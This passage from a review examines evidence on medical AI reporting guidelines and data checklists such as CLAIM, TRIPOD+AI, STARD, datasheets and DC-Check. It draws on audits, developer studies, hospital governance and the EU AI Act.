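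Spaanderman and colleagues took more care than most to check their own scoring. Three reviewers separately scored the same set of papers, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for CLAIM and 0.68 for FUTURE-AI. They discussed their differences, scored the same papers again some weeks later, and reached 0.80 and 0.92. Agreement would probably be lower on papers the reviewers hadn't already seen, and a single reviewer scored each of the remaining papers.

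A newer audit found higher average adherence but a worse gap in external validation. Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, examined ten studies of AI for a disease that destroys the bone around dental implants. The models find or measure bone loss on X-rays or, in one case, predict whether the implant will fail. Mean adherence to CLAIM was 73%, and the best paper reached 82.5%, but none of the studies included external validation.

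When 40 checklist items apply, a missing external validation lowers a study's score by 2.5 percentage points, the same as a missing registration number. External validation matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. An average score of 73% is therefore a poor guide to whether the models work elsewhere, and the results for individual items are more useful.

### The data items that papers leave out

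Much the same items are missing from one audit to the next, and many of them concern data:

- **Missing values.** Only 8% of the tumour papers explained how they handled missing data. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, which scored 34 imaging studies and found an average adherence of 71%, the figure was 21%.
- **Sample size.** Spaanderman and colleagues found an intended sample size, with a reason for it, in 4% of papers. Fanelli and colleagues found one in a single study out of ten.
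- **Who is in each part of the data.** None of the ten dental studies described the patients in the training and test sets separately. Most of the papers that Koçak and colleagues examined didn't either.
- **Disagreement over labels.** Of the 34 studies in the radiotherapy review, 18% reported how far the people who labelled or measured the images agreed with one another or with themselves.
- **Mistakes.** Fewer than 20% of the tumour papers looked at the cases that the model got wrong.

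These omissions overlap with DC-Check's questions on cleaning, label noise, splitting and testing beyond the average. That supports the choice of questions, since readers can't find the answers in most papers. But a team may have taken a step without reporting it. If a paper doesn't mention missing data, the team may have had complete records, dropped every patient with a gap, or filled the gaps with averages. The audit scores all three cases as zero.

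Among papers published since 2020, Koçak and colleagues also found that sample-size explanations and diagrams of patient selection had become more common, while descriptions of pre-processing had become less common. The correlations are modest, and the sample includes only papers from reviews that published item-by-item scores. Still, the decline is discouraging because readers need descriptions of pre-processing to know how a team cleaned its data.

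### Why scores against different guidelines are hard to compare

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, audited 53 studies of models that predict how ill a Covid-19 patient will become. Mean adherence was 34% overall, 38% in the 31 studies that used conventional statistics, such as logistic regression, and 28% in the 22 that used machine learning. The difference between the two groups has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 15 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

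The trouble is that the two groups sat different exams. Partheniadis and colleagues scored the conventional studies against the original TRIPOD guideline of 2015 and the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI, which came out in April 2024. They wanted to avoid penalising a study for omitting something irrelevant to its method. But TRIPOD+AI often demands more on the same subject:

| Subject | Conventional studies, TRIPOD | Machine-learning studies, TRIPOD+AI |
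|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 90% | 23% |
| Handling of missing data | 35% | 9% |
| Reason for the sample size | 0% | 0% |
| Interpretation of the results | 97% | 0% |
| Protocol, data and other supporting information | 74%, as one item | 68%, 0%, 14%, 32% and 32%, as five items |

In the last row, the audit matches a single TRIPOD item with five TRIPOD+AI items, on conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, data sharing and code sharing, which average 29%. A conventional study that mentioned its supplementary material could earn full marks, while a machine-learning study that disclosed just as much might get one point out of five. The zero for interpretation probably has a similar cause, because under TRIPOD+AI interpretation should include a discussion of fairness.

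Partheniadis and colleagues acknowledge that the totals should be compared cautiously because the checklists differ. They could have avoided much of this problem by scoring all 53 studies against TRIPOD+AI, which covers both regression and machine learning models. The audit shows that both groups reported too little, but it doesn't establish that people who use machine learning are worse at reporting.

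The 28% also does not measure how well researchers follow TRIPOD+AI, because the newest study in the sample appeared in 2023, before the guideline existed. The original TRIPOD had been available for years, and 16 of the 53 studies reported following it, but only seven supplied a completed checklist.

A study can also score low because the guideline doesn't fit it. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for the first small trials of an AI system with real patients and clinicians, and it includes items on how staff learned to use the system and how often they disagreed with it. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, applied it to 19 studies of AI for this eye disease. The studies reported 85% of the general items, such as objectives and conflicts of interest, but only 30% of those specific to AI. No study cited the guideline, which appeared in May 2022,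 after many of them were published.

The reviewers treated a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent. Judging by their titles, several of the 19 seem to be comparisons of algorithms on eye scans, which clinicians may not have used at all. A study without users would still lose points for not describing how users were trained. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, these instruments serve different purposes and "should not be regarded as interchangeable".

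### Orthopaedic abstracts before and after TRIPOD+AI

An audit at one point in time can't show what a guideline changed. Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, therefore compared abstracts from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with abstracts from the 18 months after it. All 522 were about AI models in orthopaedics, for example for detecting fractures or predicting the result of an operation. Singh checked four items that the guideline wants in an abstract:

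| Item | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of performance named | 96.7% | 98.4% | 0.35 |
| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% | 0.11 |
| Performance with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% | 0.61 |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.89 |

No abstract met all four criteria in either period, almost entirely because so few mentioned a registration (last row). Only four of the 522 abstracts did, so at most four could have met every criterion.

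The second row is the most relevant to data. The share of abstracts giving the number of events rose from 36% to 44%, while the share giving the number of participants fell from 82% to 75%. Either change could be due to chance.

Singh correctly concludes that reporting has not measurably improved. The rise of 7.2 percentage points in the second row has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 16 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight decline to a sizeable improvement. The comparison includes too few abstracts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise smaller than about 12 points.

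Eighteen months is also a short time in publishing. A paper published in June 2024 was probably written before the guideline was available, so the "after" group contains many papers that the guideline couldn't have influenced. Singh notes that many authors still followed PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews, incompletely at least seven years after its publication. Only one rater assessed the abstracts, and a full paper may report items that its abstract omits. The study is reasonable evidence that publishing TRIPOD+AI didn't quickly transform orthopaedic abstracts, but repeating it later would be more informative.

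### Encouraging authors and requiring a checklist

In February 2016, *Radiology* began to require a completed checklist with every research manuscript. For studies of how accurately a test detects a disease, it required STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which it had previously only endorsed. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, compared 39 such studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29 items. The average difference was 2.2 items (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3).

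A before-and-after comparison in one journal can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes during those four years. Reporting of such studies was already improving. Stahl and colleagues cite an audit of papers on CT scans of blood vessels in which the STARD score rose by 0.30 items a year between 2003 and 2011. At that rate, the score would rise by 1.2 items in four years without any new rule, although that audit used an older and shorter version of STARD.

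The same team had already studied a journal with a weaker policy. *European Radiology* started encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017 but didn't require it. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, scored 114 of its papers from the same two years with the same 29 items. The mean score rose from 15.1 to 16.3.

Subtracting one gain from the other leaves 1.0 item as the apparent advantage of requiring the checklist over encouraging its use. A rough 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so the two journals' totals don't settle the matter. The individual items tell more. Each cell gives the share of papers that reported the item in 2015 and in 2019:

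| Item | *Radiology* (required) | *European Radiology* (encouraged) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of patient numbers at each stage | 38%, 96% | 21%, 50% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56%, 93% | 45%, 54% |
| Patients' characteristics at the start | 62%, 93% | 55%, 61% |
| Handling of missing data | 31%, 22% | 29%, 25% |
| Handling of unclear test results | 28%, 22% | 17%, 6% |
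| Intended sample size and the reason for it | 5%, 11% | 7%, 4% |

The requirement in *Radiology* probably affected the first three. Nearly every paper had a diagram by 2019, and the increase was twice as large as in *European Radiology*. Editors can quickly check for the diagram, and authors can draw one in an afternoon from records they already have.

The last three items are harder to supply at that stage. A team that never worked out how many patients it needed can't honestly report having done so, and one that dropped patients with missing results may prefer not to draw attention to it. These items stayed rare in both journals, even where a completed checklist was compulsory. The small falls in *Radiology* mean little because they are based on few papers (for missing data, 12 of 39 against 6 of 27). But there is no sign of improvement on the items most useful for judging the condition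 of the data.

The reviewers knew which year each paper came from, which could have made them score later papers more generously. They also left out papers that developed a model, so the results concern diagnostic tests in general and apply to machine learning only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because CLAIM was based on STARD and the same journals publish both kinds of study. The modest gain is typical. *STARD 2015*, the paper that introduced the current version, reports an average improvement of 1.4 items after the first version of 2003.

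### Reporting a step and doing it

Few authors supply a completed checklist, and even when they do, the paper may not contain everything they ticked. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a study of 118 papers that cited CLAIM. About 10% included a completed checklist, while more than half mentioned following CLAIM but didn't include one.

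*Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* compared authors' completed checklists and quality scores with what their papers reported. Radiomics uses numerical features calculated from scans, such as a tumour's texture. Of 117 papers, only seven included a completed checklist or quality score. The reviewers found support in the text for a median of 81% of the ticked items. Authors who scored their own papers gave themselves an average of 7.2 points more than the reviewers thought justified. Seven papers are too few for a reliable rate, and authors who volunteer a checklist may be more careful than those who don't.

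These audits compare papers with a checklist, and an auditor who has only the paper usually can't tell whether what it reports is true. Data sharing is an exception because outsiders can test the claim. In the audit by Spaanderman and colleagues, 82 of the 325 tumour papers stated that data were available on reasonable request, and five made data available. They cite a 2022 study that followed up such statements, in which 14% of authors responded and 6.8% supplied the data. An offer to share data is easy to write, and auditors tick the item whether or not the authors intend to share.

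Most data work has no such test. A paper may state that two radiologists labelled every scan independently, and readers have to take this on trust. A reporting guideline makes the claim explicit, so that somebody could at least expose it later if it is false.

### Whether good reporting goes with good method

Reviewers often use CLAIM to measure a study's quality. The review *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* does so, but acknowledges that CLAIM's purpose is transparency and that it is not a formal tool for assessing bias. This use would be defensible if studies that report more were also better done.

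There is some evidence that better-reported studies also have a lower risk of bias. Bojsen, Elhakim and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, reviewed 33 studies. They assessed risk of bias with a modified version of QUADAS-2, an appraisal tool for diagnostic studies, and reporting with MI-CLAIM, the general checklist behind MI-CLAIM-GEN. (MI-CLAIM is separate from CLAIM.) The 15 studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of the MI-CLAIM items, and the other 18 reported 63%.

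Part of this gap may arise because poor reporting lowers both scores, even if the study was sound. If a paper doesn't explain how patients were chosen, a reviewer can't give the study credit for choosing them well. The reviewer then records an unclear risk on QUADAS-2, and enough of those ratings can keep a study out of the low-risk group. The same two people also seem to have made both judgments, so a good impression from one could have influenced the other.

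Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that a guideline produced the better studies. None of the 33 papers reported following MI-CLAIM, although 17 appeared in the years after its release. Two mentioned other guidelines. More likely, teams with an experienced statistician, enough money and time, and a journal with demanding reviewers both design better studies and describe them more fully. Koçak and colleagues found higher adherence in papers from the most highly cited journals, which fits this explanation but could also reflect the journals' editing.

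Fuller reporting wouldn't have fixed the flaws that put the stroke studies at risk of bias. Of the 18 studies not at low risk, 15 used a case-control design, compared with three of the 15 low-risk studies. In such a study, researchers compare scans from people already known to have had a stroke with scans from another group, often healthy people. This usually makes the task easier than in an emergency department, where many patients have something else wrong with them. A paper can describe this design perfectly and get full marks for reporting it, but its sensitivity and specificity will be just as inflated.

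Comparisons between audits can even seem to reverse the association. The 53 Covid-19 studies averaged 34% adherence, and all had tested their models on outside patients because Partheniadis and colleagues excluded any that hadn't. The ten dental studies averaged 73%, though none had tested on outside patients. Ranking the two groups by adherence would therefore put the studies with weaker tests first, but the guidelines and scoring rules differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly.

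High adherence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Spaanderman and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring tumour papers that included external validation, where AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. One model, built to predict which tumours would disappear completely after treatment, identified only 20% of them. Reporting this result openly follows the guidelines and lets a doctor who reads the paper decide not to use the model.

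A reporting guideline could improve a study's methods if researchers read it while planning, when they can still recruit more patients or arrange for another hospital to test the model. None of these audits recorded when researchers first read the guideline or whether they changed anything as a result.

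## Experiments and interviews with developers

Researchers have watched developers at work and interviewed them about documentation to learn what they think and do before publishing. The two experiments most relevant to data-centric checklists tested a datasheet, a short story and a software toolkit, all on tasks outside medicine. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about process checklists such as DC-Check.

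### Noticing a problem in unfamiliar data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (experiment published as a paper in 2021), asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked on a dataset they had never seen. In the scenario, a chain of jewellery shops wanted a model to detect faces in its stores, and then another to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave the engineers 171 photographs, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. They had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data.

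Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. She recorded when each engineer first mentioned an ethical problem. Some did so while working, and others only in the interview afterwards. The interview began with general questions, such as what a model trained on these data would be useful for, and ended with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of a problem | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
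|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| After a general question | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one engineer who never mentioned a problem had been given a datasheet but didn't open it. The difference in the first row favours the datasheet, but it could easily be due to chance in a group this small (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.22). Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed problems at an earlier stage of the session. She didn't compare times in minutes because she often couldn't tell exactly when someone noticed a problem. She also classified the remarks herself, from recordings that showed who had a datasheet.

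The datasheet gave away part of the answer. Boyd had written it herself, and it acknowledged that the photographs came from a source whose users were heavily male and white. A real datasheet may not disclose its dataset's main fault. Even with this help, the engineers with datasheets did only slightly better on that particular fault. By Boyd's breakdown, five of the 11 mentioned biased training data while working, compared with four of the 12 without datasheets. (The breakdown adds up to two more people than her text reports, so these figures are approximate.)

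More encouragingly for data-centric checklists, the datasheet prompted engineers to notice a problem on six occasions. In three of these cases, they were reading about something technical, such as how the images had been selected. Plain questions about provenance may therefore bring up problems without any mention of ethics.

The interview also happened to test whether questions help engineers notice problems. Of the eight engineers without datasheets who had mentioned no problem while working, three mentioned one after Boyd asked about the model's uses or what other data they would want. These questions resemble DC-Check's questions about intended use and data selection. But Boyd asked every engineer these questions, so there is no comparison group, and some may have noticed the problem earlier without thinking it worth mentioning.

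Developers can also know about a type of problem and still miss it in the data. One engineer without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition within 90 seconds and accurately described a well-known project on it, but then opened the photographs and judged them "almost uniformly distributed". This kind of bias was already notorious, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. A developer would need more specialised knowledge to suspect that all the healthy patients in an X-ray collection were children.

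### From noticing to acting

The engineers in Boyd's experiment only made plans, so it can't show whether noticing a problem leads to better data work. Four engineers, all with datasheets, suggested finding a different dataset. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project. The suggestions to find other data are a promising sign, because the Covid-19 teams should have replaced the children's X-rays, which were unsuitable, but they came from only four people.

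The engineers who wanted to correct the imbalance disagreed about what to aim for. Some wanted the photographs to match the US population or the shops' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group or similar accuracy across groups. One proposed matching the criminal population. Another, working without a datasheet, looked for ways to darken the skin in existing photographs. An engineer with a datasheet had the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ too. Many were concerned about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about them. A team can notice an imbalance with the help of a document and still not know how to correct it.

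People working in a company may know how to handle a data problem but not be free to do it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the European Union about data quality under regulation. One worked on models that predict disease, and four worked in legal and compliance roles. The interviewers described hypothetical situations and asked what would realistically happen. In one, a released model performed worse for some groups. A data scientist at a bank said the team would want to fix it but the business would still want the model live, so it became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". In another, the team didn't know where a promising dataset had come from. A machine-learning engineer said they might experiment with it anyway, "just to see if it helps".

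Both people recognised the problem, so a form that only pointed it out would have added little. These accounts describe what people expect to happen, so they can't show how often teams go ahead despite the problem.

### Behaviour and the finished model

For *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (2026), Dong, Wu and colleagues recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience. Each participant built one model to predict the risk of a bank loan and another to predict income, in two sessions of about an hour, at least a day apart. The order of the tasks varied.

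Everyone worked without help in the first session. In the second, six people read a short text about bias before starting. For the loan task, the text described unfair offers to women. The other six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures whether a model treats groups differently. Neither intervention was a checklist, and neither task was clinical.

The researchers did use a checklist, but only to score what people did. It had 12 practices, including examining the data, handling missing values, comparing models and checking predictions for bias. They measured fairness by the *false discovery rate*, the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value. They divided the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for everyone else, so a ratio of 2 means that positive predictions are wrong twice as often for the disadvantaged group, and 1 means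 that the rates are equal. Each cell gives the average for the first session and then the second:

| | Short story | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Practices followed, out of 12 | 2.8, 5.7 | 3.7, 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05, 1.65 | 2.45, 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59%, 60% | 61%, 58% |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5, 2.7 | 1.7, 3.0 |
| Effort, from 0 to 7 | 2.0, 2.3 | 1.0, 2.8 |

Nobody checked their predictions for bias in the first session. In the second, four of the six people who read the story did so without a toolkit, though they could probably guess from the story what the researchers were looking for. All six toolkit users checked for bias, but this is less impressive because the toolkit exists to do that.

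Most of the extra practices came after the data stage, and less than a fifth in either group involved exploring or preparing the data. In the toolkit group, the number of people who examined the data's basic distributions fell from three to two. A data-centric checklist is meant to change how developers explore and prepare data. This experiment gives little evidence that a general reminder about fairness or a tool for checking the finished model would do that.

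Only the toolkit clearly improved model quality. Its users' models became much fairer by the chosen measure (p < 0.01), while the improvement after the story could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The toolkit group also started with less fair models, so it had more room to improve. Using the toolkit increased mental demand and effort, but the story had no measurable effect on either.

Dong and colleagues state in their summary that the interventions maintained accuracy, but the study was too small to establish this. The toolkit group's accuracy fell by three percentage points, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of eight points to a gain of two. A loss of eight points could matter a great deal in medicine. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they can't rule out a meaningful change.

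A further weakness is that the unaided session always came first, so the results combine the effect of the intervention with that of practice. A third group that repeated the exercise without help would have separated the two effects, and a fourth group given the 12 practices as a checklist would have tested an instrument like DC-Check. Participants also had no deadlines or managers to satisfy, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what the interventions might achieve at work.

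### Why people give one-line answers

Boyd's engineers read a careful datasheet written by someone who knew the dataset's faults. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied what practitioners write when they have to complete a datasheet themselves. They asked 14 people at a large technology company to describe a dataset they had recently worked with, using a 15-page document with all 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*.

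Only one of the 11 completed forms that the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to elaborate. Many wrote little more than "Yes" when asked whether and how older versions of the dataset would remain available. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Engineers who received datasheets like these would probably have noticed less than the engineers in Boyd's study did.

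Participants mainly cited a lack of time. One said that their job was to ship products and that "nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork". Most spent between 30 minutes and three hours on the exercise. The person with the detailed answers spent five to six hours, but only one or two of those on the datasheet questions. They spent the rest recording where the company already kept the information.

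People also lacked information that their colleagues had. Those who trained models often didn't know how the data had been collected, and those who collected data struggled with questions about processing and labels. Only one person asked for help. The disease-prediction practitioner in Wang and Groth's study described a similar gap, saying that the teams who supply data "don't always know what actually matters for the model". A clinical checklist therefore needs answers from several people, as the children's hospital in Toronto found when it had a data scientist and the clinician complete its intake form together.

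Participants also wrote mainly for themselves, leaving terms unexplained. They concentrated on whether they had permission to use a dataset and thought much less about whether it was suitable. Most didn't connect the questions with possible harm until an interviewer prompted them. But some found that the questions made them think, and one team had already begun writing its own short datasheets after a dataset with no recorded origin proved useless.

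Heger and colleagues stress that they weren't evaluating datasheets. They gave everyone the full list of questions without adapting it, left out the guidance on when to answer each one, and attached no consequences to the answers. Interviews reported by Wang and Groth suggest that forms completed as part of real projects often aren't better, because practitioners said they usually wrote documentation after the work was finished. At that point, a question about data collection comes too late to change what the team collects. One person spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report. Another said their team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong".

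A general checklist can also be hard to apply. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. They note that resources designed for every setting can lack the relevance or detail people need to use them. DC-Check has the same difficulty, since it covers subjects as different as eye disease and burning buildings.

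### Checkbox culture

Critics worry that filling in a form will replace the thinking it was meant to encourage. Dong and colleagues summarise interviews by Balayn and colleagues (2023) in which fairness toolkits appeared to raise awareness of unfair algorithms, but may also have encouraged a "checkbox culture" and drawn attention away from wider harms. This can easily happen even to the people who wrote the questions, as when Seedat and colleagues apparently copied the answer about weekly updates into their retinopathy form.

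*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports similar fears from 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies who helped design a fairness checklist. One recalled that people who had ticked everything on a security checklist wrongly believed they were safe. Another warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game.

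The researchers therefore left numerical thresholds out of their checklist and used open instructions such as "scrutinize" and "define". Such instructions are harder to satisfy mechanically, but they also make it harder for a manager to tell whether the team has done the work. A requirement to report separate ages for patients with and without the disease is much easier to check. Open instructions seem better suited to new problems, and specific ones to faults that other teams have already made public.

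Most of the practitioners still wanted a checklist, because without one, fairness depended on whoever was willing to bring it up. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared for their careers. A product manager said that when time runs short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". If the company adopted a checklist, raising a problem would be part of the job.

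They also thought that a form would work better if the company tied it to a decision and made time for it. The researchers matched each stage of their checklist to points where teams already paused. One participant compared this with accessibility checks. Teams at first released products that failed those checks, but later held them back until they had fixed the problems. Heger and colleagues similarly report that people would put more effort into documentation if it sped up project approval. A hospital that adopts DC-Check would have to add such pauses itself.

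This is a sensible reply to the criticism that checklists encourage box-ticking, and people in separate studies reached much the same view, but it is still their opinion. Madaio and colleagues designed their checklist but did not test its effect, and neither of the other interview studies compared forms that could stop a release with forms that couldn't.

Tying the form to an approval could also give teams more reason to write whatever gets them approved. A compliance specialist in the study by Wang and Groth said that once lawyers had approved an initial design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next big review. In another organisation, the technical team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical team was in control. For a clinical model, one approval at the start would miss later changes in the data, so a hospital would do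 better to repeat the review before silent deployment, before staff see any predictions and after each retraining.

### Forms completed by a language model

Many of the people Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible. Language models can now write such documents convincingly. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated the plans that researchers submit to the US National Institutes of Health to explain how they will handle their data. Each of ten sample plans had three versions, one written by people, one by a GPT model and one by a Llama model. The evaluators rated the GPT versions significantly higher than the human ones (p = 0.005), but the Llama versions did no better than the human ones.

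These ratings measure readers' satisfaction, not accuracy. A plan can impress a reader even if the team could never carry it out. Many checklist answers, however, describe work a team has already done, and they can be false. To measure a model's accuracy on DC-Check, researchers would have to compare its answers with those of someone who had examined the data and code. Scoring completed forms automatically is harder to test, because human reviewers often disagree about whether an answer is adequate.

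*Less Is More?* (2026) tested dataset descriptions that language models wrote with progressively more context, and found that the additional context can make the descriptions worse. Descriptions are also hard to keep current. Two practitioners told Wang and Groth that chatbots could summarise code but couldn't keep documents up to date as a system changed, so people still had to edit them by hand. That may have changed since the interviews, which took place between April and December 2025.

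The designers of datasheets chose not to automate the answers because they wanted the makers of a dataset to reflect on it. Heger and colleagues recommend automating simple tasks, such as extracting basic facts and attaching approvals, while keeping people responsible. For a hospital dataset, software can count missing procalcitonin results and check whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets, but it can't determine from the table alone why the results are missing. A language model could suggest a likely reason, but somebody would still have to check with the doctors. The participants in the datasheet exercise left many answers blank when they didn't know them. Filling such blanks with plausible guesses would hide from readers that the information is missing.

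How much a team loses by having a model fill in the form depends on whether the form is meant to help its readers or the people who complete it. Boyd's engineers benefited from reading a datasheet, and an accurate one written by a model might have helped them just as much. A process checklist is mainly for the people who answer it. If a model completes DC-Check and the team only signs it, the team may never have the conversation in which a radiologist mentions that the comparison scans came from a children's hospital.

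A model could instead ask the team the questions and challenge vague answers. Dong and colleagues suggest short prompts at natural breaks in the work, such as a reminder during data exploration to look for gaps in representation. Boyd expects people who hear the same question at every meeting to eventually say "no" out of habit, so she suggests asking it only occasionally.

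## Hospital use, legal duties and patient outcomes

Developers told interviewers that they would take a form more seriously if somebody's decision depended on it. Hospitals can use the form to decide whether to switch a model on, and regulators can use it to decide whether to allow the model on the market.

### A checklist with a second reader

The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is a draft process checklist from an American alliance of health systems and technology companies. A *Reporter* gathers evidence from whoever has it, writes a short explanation under each question and links the supporting documents. A *Reviewer*, who may be an executive in the same organisation or an outsider, then marks whether the evidence is there and whether the team has met the criterion. DC-Check has no such reviewer, who might well have questioned the weekly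 dataset updates in the retinopathy form.

Teams go through the checklist at four checkpoints: when they have defined the problem, before a small pilot, before full deployment, and then at intervals for as long as the system runs. A hospital can also use the second checkpoint when buying a model, by asking the vendor for the evidence. That checkpoint alone has more than 140 questions, several dozen of them about data. For example:

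- Will every input be available when the model runs? The draft mentions diagnoses that staff code only after a hospital stay has ended.
- Are some groups, such as older or Black patients, more likely to have missing or poorer data?
- If the model relies on a stand-in such as cost, is there a true measure it could use instead?
- Do hospitals differ in their scanners, laboratory tests or ways of measuring heart rate?

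The first question describes the mistake that Ramadan and colleagues found in 37 of 92 studies, and the third describes the algorithm that used past costs as a measure of medical need. The checklist also covers most of what DC-Check leaves out, including calibration at each site, the effect on clinical workflow, who handles abnormal inputs, and when to stop using the system.

At 20 minutes per answer, the second checkpoint alone would take about 47 hours, and the Coalition for Health AI doesn't expect every organisation to manage every item. "Yes" is a good sign on most questions but a bad one on others, such as whether data quality is likely to differ between sites, so the form can't be scored by counting "yes" answers. Another question is whether the data source is "known for its high quality and consistency", which a team could answer from reputation alone.

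A sample entry shows what a reviewer can add. The Reporter states that emergency admissions fell after a hospital began using a model, but that Black patients were admitted more often than others at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks the criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. The entry is oddly placed, though, because it describes the results of using the model but belongs to a checkpoint that comes before the pilot.

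The form is explicitly not a pass-fail test, so an organisation has to decide which answers would stop a project. The questions came from expert groups and a survey, and most were included because at least half of respondents called them extremely important. As with STANDING Together, this is evidence of agreement. One stated purpose of the draft is "stress-testing" in real organisations, which is only starting.

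### Review inside a hospital

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the committee that oversees clinical AI at UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin. The committee covers models that affect care, such as those predicting sepsis or length of stay, but not purely financial ones. Under its first principle, every evaluation includes a test on UW Health's own live data, for both vendor models and those built in-house. Clinicians also check that the labels suit the intended use. Other criteria include the alarm rate, fairness and the effect on patients' health.

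The local test is probably the most useful of these rules, because it doesn't require access to the training data. Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model this way.

The committee doesn't necessarily review a device, such as software that reads retinal photographs, if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, the hospital can't modify it, and its performance is well known. This saves effort, but Google's experience in Thailand suggests that the exemption is risky, because problems specific to one clinic won't show up in a device's record elsewhere.

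*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's assessments of six proposed systems. The assessments combine an ethical review with simulations of a model's usefulness, financial projections and a plan for monitoring. Two of the six systems had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four may only have been waiting, so the count doesn't show that the review prevented four bad deployments. It also doesn't show how often a fault in the data, rather than cost or a lack of staff, held a system back.

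UW Health also has some outcome evidence for a model that searches hospital records for patients who may be misusing opioids. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* reports that the developers tested it on outside data and compared its performance across racial groups before deployment. A before-and-after study of more than 51,000 hospitalised adults then found 47% lower odds of readmission within 30 days (95% confidence interval 9% to 70% lower). Readmission was a secondary outcome, and the study didn't fully control for other changes over time. Nobody compared the model with a version that had skipped the pre-deployment checks, so we don't know whether those checks contributed to any reduction in readmissions.

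There is much more advice on hospital review than evidence about it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* collects recommendations that recur across published frameworks, including that a hospital panel should check whether the training data are representative. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found 19 frameworks but only six documents based on primary studies. Stogiannos, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *Black box no more*, reviewed 35 sources relevant to medical imaging in Britain. In their table, every entry in the column for the type of intervention tested is "n/a".

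### What the law asks about data

The EU's AI Act goes further than a voluntary checklist, because it obliges developers of high-risk systems to do the data work as well as describe it. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text of the main data provision, which overlaps heavily with the checklists:

| Subject in Article 10 | Nearest checklist question |
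|---|---|
| Where the data came from and how the developer collected them | DC-Check 1 |
| Labelling, cleaning and updating | DC-Check 2 and 8 |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | STANDING Together, on labels that stand in for something else |
| Possible biases, especially where outputs affect later inputs | DC-Check 7, and 1 on feedback loops |
| The people and setting the system is for | DC-Check 6 |

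A team that never assessed its data can answer DC-Check by saying so. Article 10 would require the same team to look for biases, take steps to reduce them, and work out how to fill any data gaps that prevent compliance.

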